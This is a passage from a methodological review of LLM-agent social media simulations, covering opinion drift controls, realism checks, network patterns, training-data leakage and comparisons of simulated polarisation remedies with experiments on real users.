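Longer simulations without people can at least show how far agents move. *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte, 2026) had groups of ten agents discuss subsidies for electric cars for 20 rounds, and measured their stances with six survey questions on a scale from −1 to +1. Some groups only answered the survey each round, without seeing or writing messages. The table shows the spread of opinions, which started at 0.47 in every group.

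| Model | After 20 rounds of surveys only | After 20 rounds of discussion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.14 | 0.16 |

With Claude Opus 5, most of the disagreement disappeared even though no agent had heard from another. A researcher who ran only the discussion would probably have concluded that the agents had persuaded one another. With GPT-4.1, the discussion did bring opinions together. Its effect was larger than a comparison with the starting spread would suggest, because opinions would have moved apart without it.

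The pattern changed when the agents had profiles that committed them firmly to one side. Without discussion, every agent stayed on its side for all 20 rounds in all five models tested. With discussion, 40% of the agents running on Claude Opus 5 were no longer on their starting side, while groups running on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash remained divided. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues call this loss of an assigned stance "alignment drift". Unlike simulation drift, it involves no comparison with a human group, and real people might also have changed sides after 20 rounds.

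A trial that runs for many rounds needs a control in which agents answer the same questions without reading anything. The control takes few resources to run, and it shows how much of the change in opinion the platform could have caused. It can also show that a model is unsuitable for the trial. If agents lose most of their disagreement just by answering a survey, as the uncommitted ones running on Claude Opus 5 did, a remedy for polarisation has much less disagreement to reduce, and a finding of no effect would be weak evidence that the remedy doesn't work.

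## Whether simulated platforms resemble real ones

Agents on a simulated platform write posts, answer some users and ignore others, and form a network of ties. Real platforms record the same things about their users, so researchers can compare the two. But a good match is a reason to trust a conclusion only if it covers the parts of the simulation that the conclusion depends on.

### Kinds of check

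The quickest check is to ask judges whether the output looks real. The judges may be experts, paid online workers, the researchers themselves or another LLM. However, people are poor at recognising machine-written text. Larooij and Törnberg also point out in their review that a test is easier to pass when judges see one text at a time than when they see real and generated texts side by side.

A statistical comparison measures the same quantity in the simulation and on a real platform, such as the share of toxic replies. Two samples of real data would also differ, so the comparison needs a baseline for how much difference to expect. Checks of internal consistency need no outside data. A researcher might test whether agents act in line with their profiles, or whether small changes to the settings have sensible effects. These checks can reveal faults, but they can't show that the simulation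 resembles a real platform.

Robert Sargent, a simulation specialist, argues that validation should aim at operational validity, meaning that the output is accurate enough for the model's purpose across the situations it is meant to cover. The same flaw can therefore matter in one trial and not in another. If a trial hides follower counts, agents need to choose whom to follow as people do, but their use of emojis hardly matters. If a trial promotes posts that a classifier scores highly for empathy, the wording of posts matters a great deal because it affects which ones are promoted.

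### What researchers usually check

Larooij and Törnberg found 35 studies, up to March 2025, in which LLM agents interacted and stood in for people. In 22 of them, the main validation was entirely subjective, and 15 had no other kind. They describe this as reliance on "believability", but their subjective category also includes informal comparisons with well-known social patterns. Twelve studies used data from people as a main check. Comparison with human data was particularly common in the studies of social media. The overall figures also cover simulated towns, wars and games of Minecraft, so they may make the social-media work look weaker than it is.

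The more rigorous comparisons often checked whether the agents' text resembled real posts, although the studies aimed to test an algorithm or a platform feature. Larooij and Törnberg argue that operational validity depends more on when and how users react to one another.

They also argue that LLMs make the old problems of agent-based models worse. LLMs are opaque and unpredictable, can reduce the members of a group to stereotypes, and can invent things, so that an agent recalls an event it never experienced. LLMs also need far more computing power than simple rules, which discourages researchers from running the many variations that would show which assumptions matter. Older models already had enough adjustable settings to fit almost any data, and with an LLM every word of the prompt becomes another setting.

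Flexibility is a more serious objection than computing cost or opacity, because a researcher who keeps rewording a prompt until the output looks right can match a real platform without learning anything about how it works. Computing costs may fall, and researchers can partly manage opacity by measuring how agents respond to each situation, as Baumann and Starnini did for resharing.

### How closely the text matches

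In *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset*, Münker, Schwager and colleagues (2026) collected replies to posts about German and American politics on X. They showed Qwen3 8B three posts with a user's real replies, then asked it to answer a fourth post as that user. They also fine-tuned a version of the model on 5,000 such examples in each language. To compare the model's replies with people's, they averaged many linguistic features over each set and calculated the cosine similarity of the averages, which is 1 when the features occur in the same proportions.

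| Features compared with human replies | English, prompted | English, fine-tuned | German, prompted | German, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style, complexity and moral language | 0.841 | 0.896 | 0.791 | 0.805 |
| Grammar | 0.942 | 0.982 | 0.950 | 0.975 |
| Topic, emotion and sentiment | 0.975 | 0.982 | 0.970 | 0.987 |
| Shares of replies in clusters with similar meanings | 0.898 | 0.962 | 0.802 | 0.971 |

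Fine-tuning helped on every measure. But the high scores for emotion are misleading, because the prompted model expressed positive emotions significantly more often than people did. For example, human replies might be 60% angry, 20% joyful, 10% optimistic and 10% sad. If a model's replies were 50% angry and 30% joyful, with the rest unchanged, the similarity would still be 0.98, even though joyful replies would be 50% more common. An average also doesn't measure variety, since a thousand copies of one typical reply could have the same average as a thousand different replies.

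The prompted model wrote more complex sentences than people did, and its replies covered a wider range of topics, so LLM text is at least as varied as human text in some respects. Münker and colleagues suggest that models tend to produce "ideal" communication, without the errors and inconsistencies of real posts.

They also trained classifiers to label replies as human, prompted or fine-tuned. They measured performance with F1, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. In English, the best classifier scored 0.80 for prompted replies, 0.64 for fine-tuned ones and 0.65 for human ones. A classifier that recognised every prompted reply and guessed between the other two kinds would score about 0.5 on each of those, so the fine-tuned replies were fairly hard to tell from human ones. A classifier that used only how often each word appeared scored 0.78 on prompted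 replies, which suggests that their vocabulary made them easier to identify.

Imitating a particular person is harder than imitating X users in general. Schwager and colleagues compared generated replies with the real ones using BLEU, which measures shared words and phrases and is 1 for identical texts. Their best English model scored 0.083. One post complained about a meeting that could have been an email. The real user answered "Story of my life", while the fine-tuned model wrote "You should be grateful you have a job."

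Low scores are partly unavoidable because people are unpredictable. Park and colleagues' survey study measured that unpredictability by retesting participants, but there is no such retest for these replies. Scores also vary between datasets, so a BLEU score means little without a comparison on the same data. *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks* (2025), an earlier benchmark of politicians and their followers on Twitter, reports a score of 0.239 for a smaller fine-tuned model on English replies.

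### A computational Turing test

In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues tested nine open models on three platforms. They used 20 replies from each of 250 X users, 492 users of Reddit's politics forum and 59 groups of similar Bluesky accounts. They trained a classifier to tell real replies from generated ones, instead of asking human judges. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

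When the models had only a written description of the user, the classifier was right at least 85% of the time on every platform. The best set-ups, which added examples of the user's replies and relevant earlier posts, mostly lowered its accuracy to between 75% and 85%. A model with 70 billion parameters did no better than smaller ones. Models that had not been trained to follow instructions were harder to detect than those that had, so the instruction-trained models usually used as agents may be less human-like.

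Pagan and colleagues then examined which features distinguished the models' posts from human ones. On X, hashtags and emojis were among the strongest clues at first, but better prompts largely removed that difference. Toxicity was an important clue on all three platforms, and its relative importance on X and Reddit grew after the prompts improved. Some models also still differed from people in their emotional language, in positive emotion on X and Bluesky and in negative emotion on Reddit. It is unfortunate for research on polarisation that better prompts fixed the formatting but not the emotional tone.

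The researchers also report a trade-off between sounding human and saying what the real user said. The prompts that best fooled the classifier reduced the median similarity in meaning to the real reply from 0.25 to 0.20 on Reddit and from 0.18 to 0.16 on X. But a further test suggests that the two aims are mostly unrelated rather than opposed. The models wrote 20 candidate replies to each post, and the researchers picked the most human-sounding one and the one closest in meaning to the real reply. The two picks matched 5% to 10% of the time, whereas unrelated criteria would agree 5% of the time and conflicting ones less often. Choosing the most human-sounding candidate barely changed similarity in meaning, which was 0.19 on Reddit and 0.17 on X.

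Agents differ from people in toxicity, but they may be either more or less toxic. Larooij and Törnberg's published review, *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (2025), describes LLM text as often exaggeratedly polite, wordy and eloquent. But this probably depends on the prompt, since Nudo and colleagues saw excess toxicity in agents given tweet histories but not in those given only a political leaning. Either error could distort a trial of a remedy for hostility. If the agents are too polite, the remedy has little hostility to remove, and if they are too hostile, it may look more useful than it would be with real users.

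### Who replies to whom

Composta, Fontana and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents*, compared conversations as well as text. They ran 100 agents on the Y Social platform for 21 simulated days, and took the agents' political coalitions, activity levels and average toxicity from Twitter data on the 2022 Italian election. The agents discussed immigration, civil rights, nuclear energy and a state income for the poor. The researchers tried two models, two starting networks and two feeds, with ten runs of each combination.

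For each of four coalitions, researchers calculated the share of replies that went to its own members, then correlated the four simulated shares with the four real ones. The median correlation was 0.85 with a feed based mainly on recent posts from followed accounts, and about 0.6 with random posts. For replies between coalitions, which gave twelve pairs of numbers, the medians were only 0.17 to 0.4.

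Composta and colleagues conclude that the agents reproduced contact within coalitions fairly well, but the evidence is weaker than it appears. With only four pairs of numbers, unrelated data would reach a correlation of 0.85 about 7.5% of the time, and running the simulation more times would not add coalitions. The simulation also copied the coalitions' real sizes, so agents that replied to people at random would send more replies within a large coalition than within a small one. Such agents could reproduce part of the pattern without any political preferences. A high correlation also does not show that the simulated shares were close to the real ones, since it would be 1 even if every simulated share were half the real one.

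Simulated hostility matched real hostility less well. To compare the most toxic replies, the researchers used the toxicity level that 95% of replies stayed below. The correlations with real data varied widely between runs, although both models were "uncensored" versions that don't refuse controversial topics. The agents also varied less than people in tone and toxicity. A simulation with too few very hostile users could underestimate the effect of a remedy that targets them, even if its average toxicity is right.

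Composta and colleagues also describe the agents' network as realistic, but in half of the set-ups every agent began with a tie to every other agent, and agents almost never unfollowed anyone. Those networks must have stayed almost fully connected, unlike the network of any large platform.

Gu, Luo and colleagues compared networks more directly in *Language-Grounded Co-evolution of Opinions and Ties*. They again tested LLMs against an equation-based model, this time with five LLMs and about 1,000 active users in each of three datasets, on COVID-19 vaccines, the war in Ukraine and the 2024 American election. On the vaccine data, the LLMs' error in modularity, a measure of how clearly a network divides into communities, was between 0.026 and 0.029, compared with 0.064 for the equations. On the election data, the equations more closely matched the real distances between users and the real similarity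 between connected users.

These matches partly reflect tuning. At each step, an agent reconsidered its ties with a fixed probability. The most realistic networks came from probabilities of 0.03 for the election data, 0.2 for vaccines and 0.5 for Ukraine, and nothing in the LLM could have been used to predict these values. A fairer test would set the probability using data from one period, then use it to predict the network in the next.

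The results for opinions were weaker. Overall accuracy was usually 80% to 90%, mainly because most real users kept their stance. Among users who changed stance, the LLMs predicted the new one correctly 34% to 46% of the time, compared with 33% for random updates and 34% to 41% for the equations. Models that change stances too readily also score too well on this measure. With three possible stances, a rule that moved every user at random to one of the other two would be right for half of the users who changed and wrong for everyone else.

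### The friendship paradox

Researchers often check a simulation against a well-known pattern instead of a particular dataset. In *Can Generative Agent-Based Modeling Replicate the Friendship Paradox in Social Media Simulations?*, Orlando, Russo and colleagues (2025) tested for the friendship paradox, in which people's friends tend to have more friends than they do. They based 100 agents on Twitter users who had discussed the 2020 American election, and another 100 on users from a dataset about the QAnon conspiracy theory. Over three runs for each group, 86% of the election agents and 82% of the QAnon agents had fewer followers than the average account they followed. Orlando and colleagues conclude that this validates the method.

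But the paradox is largely arithmetic. An account with 100 followers appears on 100 people's lists, and an account with one follower appears on one. If users have m followers on average, and the variance of their follower counts is v, then averaging over all ties gives:

Average followers of a followed account = m + v / m

If users have 5 followers on average, with a variance of 25, the average followed account has 10 followers. It has more followers than the average user in any network where follower counts differ. Cantwell, Kirkley and Newman (2020), in *The friendship paradox in real and model networks*, work out the theory for networks of mutual friendships, where the same effect appears. *Network Weirdness* (2014) shows that comparing users with the average of their contacts almost always produces a paradox, even in a random network.

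A high percentage is therefore not surprising. In a random network where everyone follows five others, about two thirds of users would have fewer followers than the average account they follow. The simulated figures are higher, which suggests some agents were more popular than chance would make them, but doesn't explain why. A better comparison would keep each agent's number of followers and shuffle everything else. *Network Weirdness* did this and found that shuffling weakened or removed a stricter version of the paradox, but not the ordinary one.

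People on real platforms also tend to follow accounts that are more active than they are, but the simulations did not reproduce this consistently. Only 35% of agents in the election simulation followed accounts that, on average, posted more than they did, compared with 53% in the QAnon simulation. Orlando and colleagues nonetheless report that all the variants of the paradox arise naturally.

### One pattern, many mechanisms

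Even a pattern that doesn't follow from arithmetic alone can have several causes. Attention becomes unequal if new users prefer accounts that are already popular, if the feed promotes popular posts, or if some users post much more than others. Ties between like-minded people can come from the platform's suggestions or from users' own choices.

Different mechanisms can produce the same network, and the effect of changing a platform depends on which mechanism is at work. For example, 90% of ties on each of two platforms might join people from the same party. The first platform suggests only people from the user's own party, and users accept anyone it suggests. The second suggests people at random, but users reject most of those from the other party. Switching to random suggestions would create many ties across parties on the first platform but change nothing on the second, where suggestions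 are already random. A simulation that matches the 90% figure could have either mechanism, so the match can't show which remedy would work.

A simulation that matches several unrelated patterns from a real platform with the same settings gives stronger evidence of resemblance than one that matches a single pattern, because fewer mechanisms can produce them all. A more direct test is whether the simulation correctly predicts how people react to a change to the platform.

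### What the LLM may have read

An LLM can also reproduce a social pattern because its training data described it, which Larooij and Törnberg call a form of data leakage. The training data includes scientific literature, so agents may appear to discover a phenomenon that those studies had already reported.

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli reported that groups of LLM agents develop shared social conventions. Barrie and Törnberg objected that data leakage could produce the same observations. The response, *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), accepts that contamination is an important problem but maintains that it does not explain the main findings.

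Agents may reproduce a social pattern because the model's training data described it, but the risk of such leakage depends on the pattern. Almost any set of choices about whom to follow will produce the friendship paradox, so agents do not need to have learned about it in training. Leakage is a more plausible explanation when agents conform to a majority or sort themselves into party camps, because they can do both just by writing text that follows a familiar story. A separate risk is that a model trained on accounts of the 2020 election will repeat what people said afterwards instead of reacting to its feed.

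To address the first problem, researchers could invent a setting in which a known mechanism should produce an unfamiliar result. If agents still produce the textbook pattern, the model is probably repeating it from its training data. Using events from after that data ends would deal with the second problem.

### The case for unrealistic models

Many modellers would say that they build minimal models to explain a mechanism, not to resemble a real platform. Schelling's grid, for example, leaves out nearly everything about a city so that readers can follow the one mechanism that remains.

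This reply defends claims about what is possible. Larooij and Törnberg's simulation of a chronological feed, for instance, shows that a segregated network can form even when the platform doesn't favour popular or like-minded posts, and unrealistic emojis don't weaken that claim. The reply doesn't defend the claim that real networks become segregated in the same way, or any estimate of how much a remedy would help. It also doesn't defend a ranking of remedies, because a mechanism missing from the model could affect one remedy more than another.

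*Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (Zhao, Pham and Vincent, 2026) offers a scale for matching claims to evidence. The table applies this scale to a simulation of polarisation.

| Level | What the researchers have | What they can claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A working simulation with no defined target | The technique can be explored |
| 1 | A measure of polarisation that the simulation reproduces | These agents can produce the pattern |
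| 2 | A hypothesis linking parts of the simulation to real causes | This is one possible explanation, open to testing |
| 3 | Evidence for those parts, such as survey-based opinions or a real platform's ranking rule | The explanation is more plausible, depending on the evidence |

Zhao and colleagues warn that researchers often use evidence that a single agent works well to support claims about the whole society. They also argue that a level 1 simulation cannot test new interventions, because it has no stated explanation of what causes the pattern. However, the levels do not measure accuracy. For example, profiles taken from a real survey count as evidence, even though Michailidis and colleagues found that the wording of profiles can strongly affect segregation.

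It is also hard to call an LLM simulation minimal. A reader can work through Schelling's rule by hand, but the word "Republican" in a prompt brings in everything the model has learned about Republicans. Larooij and Törnberg therefore doubt that LLM agents suit this kind of theoretical work.

One way around the problem is to use the LLM to find a simple rule, then test that rule without the LLM. A researcher could measure how often agents follow members of their own party and the other party, then put only those two rates into an ordinary agent-based model. If the same segregation appears, the preference is enough to explain it without posts, memories or biographies. If it doesn't, the researcher can restore these one at a time to find out what else is needed.

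## Whether predicted effects match experiments on people

A simulated platform can look quite unlike a real one and still help someone choose a remedy, as long as it predicts the remedy's effect correctly. Suppose that 5% of replies on a real platform are toxic, and that a new ranking would reduce this to 4%. A simulation in which the share falls from 12% to 11% overstates toxicity but correctly predicts a drop of one percentage point. A simulation in which the share starts at 5% and stays there matches the real platform's current share but wrongly predicts that the new ranking would have no effect.

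The decisive test of a simulation is whether an intervention has the same effect on agents as on people. How closely the effects must match depends on the simulation's purpose. It only needs to rank remedies correctly to help researchers choose which to try on people, but weighing a remedy against its cost also requires an accurate estimate of the effect's size.

Evidence from outside social media suggests that LLMs rank effects by size more accurately than they estimate the sizes themselves. *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (Gui and Toubia, 2023) describes a comparison by Hewitt and colleagues that covered 70 nationally representative American studies. GPT-4's predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones but were systematically too large. In another comparison, LLMs reproduced only about half of the effects from 11 experiments in behavioural economics.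 Few researchers have made such comparisons for a whole simulated platform, and the two clearest cases concern news and voting, not polarisation.

### Adding news to the feed

The more recent case is *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, by Li and colleagues. At each of 20 steps, each agent, run on GPT-4o-mini, received 40 real tweets and could like, comment, repost or follow. The researchers randomly assigned agents to five versions of the feed, and 13,835 agents acted at least once. The table shows estimates for a typical agent.

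| Version | Agents | News engagements per step | News as a share of all actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged feed | 2,447 | 0.027 | 1.1% |
| Two news posts replace random posts | 2,852 | 0.227 | 7.6% |
| Four news posts replace random posts | 2,827 | 0.363 | 12.0% |
| Two news posts, apparently from celebrities | 2,831 | 0.347 | 15.0% |
| Two news posts, in first and third place | 2,878 | 1.618 | 40.8% |

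Li and colleagues compared their agents with people in a 2024 field experiment, in which Yu and colleagues made YouTube recommend more news. The share of news in what people watched rose by 16.29 percentage points. The YouTube users received a larger increase in news than the agents did, so Li and colleagues divided each effect by the increase in the share of news in the feed.

| | YouTube users | Agents, two news posts | Agents, four news posts |
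|---|---|---|---|
| Dose, in percentage points | 18.30 − 6.31 = 11.99 | 6.22 − 1.29 = 4.93 | 11.15 − 1.29 = 9.86 |
| Effect, in percentage points | 16.29 | 6.55 | 10.98 |
| Effect per point of dose | 16.29 / 11.99 = 1.36 | 6.55 / 4.93 = 1.33 | 10.98 / 9.86 = 1.11 |

Much of the close match between 1.36 and 1.33 follows from arithmetic. If users picked at random from whatever they saw, each extra point of news in the feed would add one point of news to their activity, for a ratio of exactly 1. The simulation had to predict how far people's ratio would exceed 1, and that excess was 0.36 for people and 0.33 or 0.11 for agents.

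The version with two news posts, which gave the better match, also had the less similar dose. YouTube's increase of 11.99 points is closer to the dose in the version with four news posts, where the ratio was 1.11. Going from two posts to four added 4.93 points of news to the feed but only 4.43 points to agents' activity. If that rate continued, a dose of 11.99 points would produce an effect of about 12.9 points, roughly a fifth less than the effect on people.

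The human figure also depends on how the dose is calculated. Yu and colleagues reported a dose of 8.73 points, which would give a ratio of 1.87. Li and colleagues recalculated the dose from the public data so that it covered the same users and days as the effect. That is sensible, but the match between agents and people is fragile because it depends on which of two reasonable calculations is used. YouTube also recommends more of whatever people watch, so part of the human dose may be a result of the effect, whereas the agents' feeds did not respond to their behaviour.

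Even a perfect match would have limited scope, because the people watched videos on YouTube while the agents liked and shared short posts on a copy of Twitter. The comparison also can't show whether the simulation would predict a change in polarisation, since the outcome was engagement with news and these agents had no political views in their profiles and no stances to revise.

### Why news at the top did so well

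Moving news to the top of the feed produced more than four times as much engagement as adding four posts in random places. No comparable trial has tested this change on people, and the result may largely reflect how an LLM processes a prompt.

With the unchanged feed, agents engaged with 85% of the posts in first place but only 0.7% of those in eleventh place or lower. The first three places received 70% of all actions. If those actions were spread evenly and news filled two of the three places, agents with no preference for news would still direct about 47% of their actions to it. The actual share was 40.8%. When a news post happened to come first in the unchanged feed, it received 0.94 actions on average, slightly fewer than the 0.99 for an ordinary post.

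People favour the top of a feed too, but they scroll and can stop, while an LLM receives all 40 posts in one block of text. LLMs often give uneven attention to different parts of long prompts, so Li and colleagues advise caution about the size of the effect and suggest separating a post's rank in the feed from its place in the prompt. Researchers could label each post with its position on the screen and list the posts in random order. If engagement still went to whatever came first in the text, the effect would be an artefact of prompt order.

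Position bias matters for polarisation research because bridging, chronological feeds and demoting popular posts all work by reordering posts. When simulated users respond strongly to a post's position, any such reordering will appear to have a large effect if the feed is long enough.

The prompt weakens the celebrity result because it told agents that they "may see posts from famous celebrities marked with (Verified)", which drew attention to the posts being tested. Rerunning the celebrity version without that sentence would show how much it contributed to the result.

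### A message to voters

The other comparison uses a Facebook experiment on 61 million people, which Bond and colleagues reported in 2012. During an American election, Facebook showed some users a reminder to vote, and showed others the same reminder along with friends who had already voted. The reminder with friends raised turnout by 0.39 percentage points, and the plain reminder had no detectable effect.

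In *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents*, Shirani and Bayati (2025) rebuilt this experiment in a simulator called LLM-SocioPol. They combined census profiles with a real Twitter network to make 20,000 agents, and ran each agent on one of three sizes of GPT-4.1 according to its education and occupation. They ran the simulation with every agent receiving a message, with none receiving one, and with the share receiving it rising from 20% to 40% to 80%.

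| | Simulation | Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect of the message with friends | 3.9 points | 0.39 points |
| Effect through contacts, relative to the direct effect | 0.4 to 1 | 4.7 to 1 |
| Plain reminder | 1.2 points when everyone received it | No detectable effect |

The simulation ranked the two messages correctly, but its direct effect was ten times too large. Most of the simulated effect was also direct, whereas on Facebook about 60,000 people voted because of the message itself and about 280,000 because of its effect on their contacts. The two ratios of direct to indirect effects were calculated differently, so the size of the gap is approximate, but the gap is too large for the difference in method to explain all of it.

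Shirani and Bayati offer several explanations. Their agents saw messages for up to 30 days, whereas Facebook showed its message on a single day. The agents had no jobs or families to distract them. They also could not talk to friends in person, though much of the real influence probably spread that way.

Another likely cause is the prompt, which placed the message directly above the question about how likely the agent was to vote, so the agent read "Will you?" just before answering. The earlier finding that agents conform too readily to a group fits this pattern, since the group's opinions were also in the prompt in those experiments. Agents seem to respond strongly to what is placed directly in their prompt and weakly to influence that has to pass through other agents' posts. If so, simulations will overrate remedies that address users directly, such as reminders to keep an open mind, compared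 with remedies that work by changing a network.

Shirani and Bayati also conclude that agents' stated intentions reliably predict whether they vote, but the election-day prompt built in this agreement by reminding each agent of its last stated intention and telling it to take that into account.

Even GPT-4.1's correct ordering of the messages is weak evidence, because its training data almost certainly included descriptions of the Facebook experiment, and it may be repeating the published result.

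### What feed experiments on people have found

Researchers have tested several remedies for polarisation on real users. The results are a natural standard for judging simulated trials, but few simulation studies have used them.

The largest set of trials took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election, in a collaboration between academics and Meta. In one of them, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, 2023) reduced how much 23,377 consenting users saw from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. Over three months, such sources supplied 36.2% of the treated users' feeds, compared with 53.7% for the control group. The reduction had no detectable effect on any of eight measures of political attitudes, including affective polarisation and ideological extremity. The researchers could confidently rule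 out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more.

The trial also shows how hard it is to change only one thing. Cutting like-minded content by 17.5 percentage points raised content from the other side by only 7.2 points, because sources with no clear leaning took up the rest. Treated users also compensated by becoming more likely to engage with each like-minded post they did see and less likely to engage with each post from the other side. Larooij and Törnberg's agents likewise continued to engage mainly with their own side when the platform promoted opponents' posts, which is one of the few points on which a simulated trial and a human trial recorded similar behaviour.

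One explanation Nyhan and colleagues give for the lack of an effect is that political content made up only 6.9% of what the typical Facebook user saw, and Facebook is itself a small part of most people's information. Simulated agents often discuss a single political topic and have no other source of information, so any change to their feed affects a far larger share of the information they receive.

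In the same project, Guess and colleagues put posts in chronological order on Facebook and Instagram and found no effect on polarisation. Gauthier and colleagues also found no effect on affective polarisation in 2026, when they switched users of X between its algorithmic and chronological feeds.

Experiments that expose people to opposing views have produced conflicting results. In an experiment reported in 2018, Bail and colleagues paid Twitter users to follow an automated account that reposted messages from the other side. Republicans became more conservative and Democrats changed little. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* contrasts this with a two-month Facebook experiment by Levy, published in 2021, in which counter-attitudinal news reduced affective polarisation. Levy asked people to subscribe to news outlets from the other side. The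 two results could both be right, because the trials differ in source and outcome. A news outlet may provoke less resistance than a political opponent, and Bail and colleagues measured political positions, whereas Levy measured feelings.

Reranking has done slightly better. In 2025, Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to move polarising posts down the feeds of X users. After ten days, these users felt 2.1 points warmer towards the opposing party, on a 100-point scale, than a control group did.

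Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, applied the method to Facebook, Reddit and X at the same time. Their 9,386 participants used the extension for up to six months around the 2024 American election, and each received either the platforms' usual ranking or one of five alternatives. On average, the alternatives reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. They also narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other party by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale.

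| Ranking | Effect on affective polarisation |
|---|---|
| Promote compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Promote the same qualities and demote insults and outrage | −0.042 standard deviations |
| Replace political posts with ones that challenge party stereotypes | Not significant |
| Replace political posts with ones likely to appeal to both parties | Not significant |
| Add news from credible and varied outlets | −0.044 standard deviations |

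All five estimates pointed towards less polarisation, but they are weaker evidence than five independent results because the rankings shared one control group. If that group happened to become more polarised, the same pattern would appear. Piccardi and Levy found similar effects with different methods, which is stronger evidence that polarisation fell. The first two rankings did not differ significantly, so the trial doesn't establish that demoting outrage is necessary.

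Stray and colleagues point out that 1.5 points equals about two and a half years of the long-term rise in American polarisation. They expect a larger effect if a whole platform adopted such a ranking, because the extension did not work on phones and could not change what other people posted. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, especially with added news and challenges to stereotypes, which a simulation that measured only polarisation would not detect.

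The Facebook trial and the reranking trials conflict less than they seem to. Across all their measures, Nyhan and colleagues could rule out only effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, so they could have missed an effect of 0.027. But their trial was more sensitive for affective polarisation alone, and would probably have detected an effect that small on that measure. The type of content a ranking removes or adds may therefore matter more than which side it comes from.

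### Simulated predictions beside human results

The table sets each remedy's human result beside the nearest simulated one.

| Remedy | Result in people | Nearest simulated result | Comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposing messages | Bail and colleagues: Republicans' positions moved further from the centre | Wang and colleagues: opinions less spread out | Partly, and they conflict |
| News from the other side | Levy: gap in warmth down 0.96 points | Mou and colleagues: opposing opinions brought the most toxicity of three remedies | No: feelings against tone of posts |
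| Less like-minded content | Nyhan and colleagues: no measurable effect on attitudes | Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues: recommendations based on similarity increased the spread of opinions | No: one reduced like-minded content, the other increased it |
| Newest posts first | Guess and colleagues; Gauthier and colleagues: no effect on affective polarisation | Larooij and Törnberg: no improvement in cross-party ties | No: feelings against ties |
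| Promoting empathy or reasoning | Stray and colleagues: no significant effect | Larooij and Törnberg: cross-party ties up from 8% to 13% | No: similar rankings, but feelings against ties |
| Promoting posts with appeal across parties | Stray and colleagues: no significant effect | Törnberg and colleagues: more contact and less toxicity | No: feelings against contact and tone |
| Demoting polarising posts | Piccardi and colleagues: warmth towards the other party up 2.1 points | No close equivalent | No |
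| Adding news | Stray and colleagues: affective polarisation down 0.044 standard deviations | Li and colleagues: more engagement with news | No: feelings against engagement |

Only one row allows even a rough comparison of outcomes between a simulation and an experiment, and their results point in opposite directions. The other rows neither support nor undermine the simulations, because experiments on people mostly measure how participants feel about the other party, while simulations mostly measure the number of ties between agents, the tone of posts or positions on one topic.

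The row on empathy and reasoning is the most frustrating, because the two studies' rankings are similar enough for a proper test. Larooij and Törnberg ranked posts using Perspective API scores for qualities such as reasoning and compassion, and so did Stray's team. For a test, Larooij and Törnberg's agents only needed to rate both parties before and after the run. Michailidis and colleagues' agents already gave such ratings before their run. Another test could use the likes, shares and other actions that Stray's team recorded, which could show whether participants engaged more across party lines.

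### When the prompt changes more than the feed

A treatment effect is only meaningful if everything else stays the same. In an experiment on people, random assignment ensures this, because participants have a past and a personality that the treatment can't alter. An agent has only its prompt, so the LLM fills in whatever the prompt leaves out, and may do so differently when the treatment changes.

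Gui and Toubia demonstrated the problem in a study of grocery purchases. For each of 40 products, they told GPT-4o-mini the price and asked whether a customer would buy it, testing 11 prices from zero to twice the normal level. They put the same questions to about 1,000 Americans. People bought less as the price rose, whereas the simulated customers bought most at middling prices and less when the product was cheap.

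The likely reason emerged when the researchers asked the LLM to fill in other details. At a higher price, it assumed that the customer had paid more last time, that competing products cost more and that the product would stay fresh for longer. In real shops these things do go together. But the researchers wanted to change one price and leave the rest of the shop alone. Their prompt did not distinguish between two questions, which statisticians write as:

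P(purchase | do(price = $6)) and P(purchase | price = $6)

LLMs learn mostly from records of ordinary life. When asked how likely a purchase is at $6, they therefore tend to estimate the chance of a purchase in the kind of situation where the price happens to be $6, rather than the chance of a purchase if someone sets the price at $6.

The same confusion could affect a simulation of a redesigned feed. If a bridging ranking fills an agent's feed with courteous posts, the LLM may treat the agent as a member of a polite community and write replies typical of one. The ranking would then appear to have made people more courteous, when the LLM had in effect replaced them with more courteous people. Similarly, if the agent sees no follower counts, the LLM may write as though the agent were on a small, friendly platform.

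Researchers can use Gui and Toubia's fill-in-the-blank method to check whether changing the feed also changes the people the agents simulate. They show agents each version of the feed, then ask about facts the feed can't have changed, such as how often the person argued about politics last year. If the answers differ between versions, the agents are simulating different people.

Adding these facts to the profile can make predictions less accurate, because whatever the prompt mentions strongly influences the agent's choices, as party labels did in Michailidis and colleagues' profiles. When Gui and Toubia fixed the price of a competing product, simulated customers bought Coca-Cola only if it cost no more than the competitor, a rule that few real shoppers follow so strictly. In another test, they expanded a profile from 14 characteristics to 30, and predictions improved at first and then got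 worse.

Gui and Toubia recommend telling the LLM about the experiment instead. When they explained in the prompt that the price was random and that the customer didn't know this, the average error for GPT-4o-mini fell from 0.532 to 0.397, where an error of 1 would mean predicting that everyone buys when nobody does. Across all the models they tested, the error fell by between 1% and more than 60%.

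However, the revised prompt also changed the LLM's role from a customer to an expert predicting what a customer would do. Chen and colleagues found that this kind of switch by itself makes LLMs harder to persuade, so the improvement may not come entirely from the information about random prices. A fair test would change the role and the information separately.

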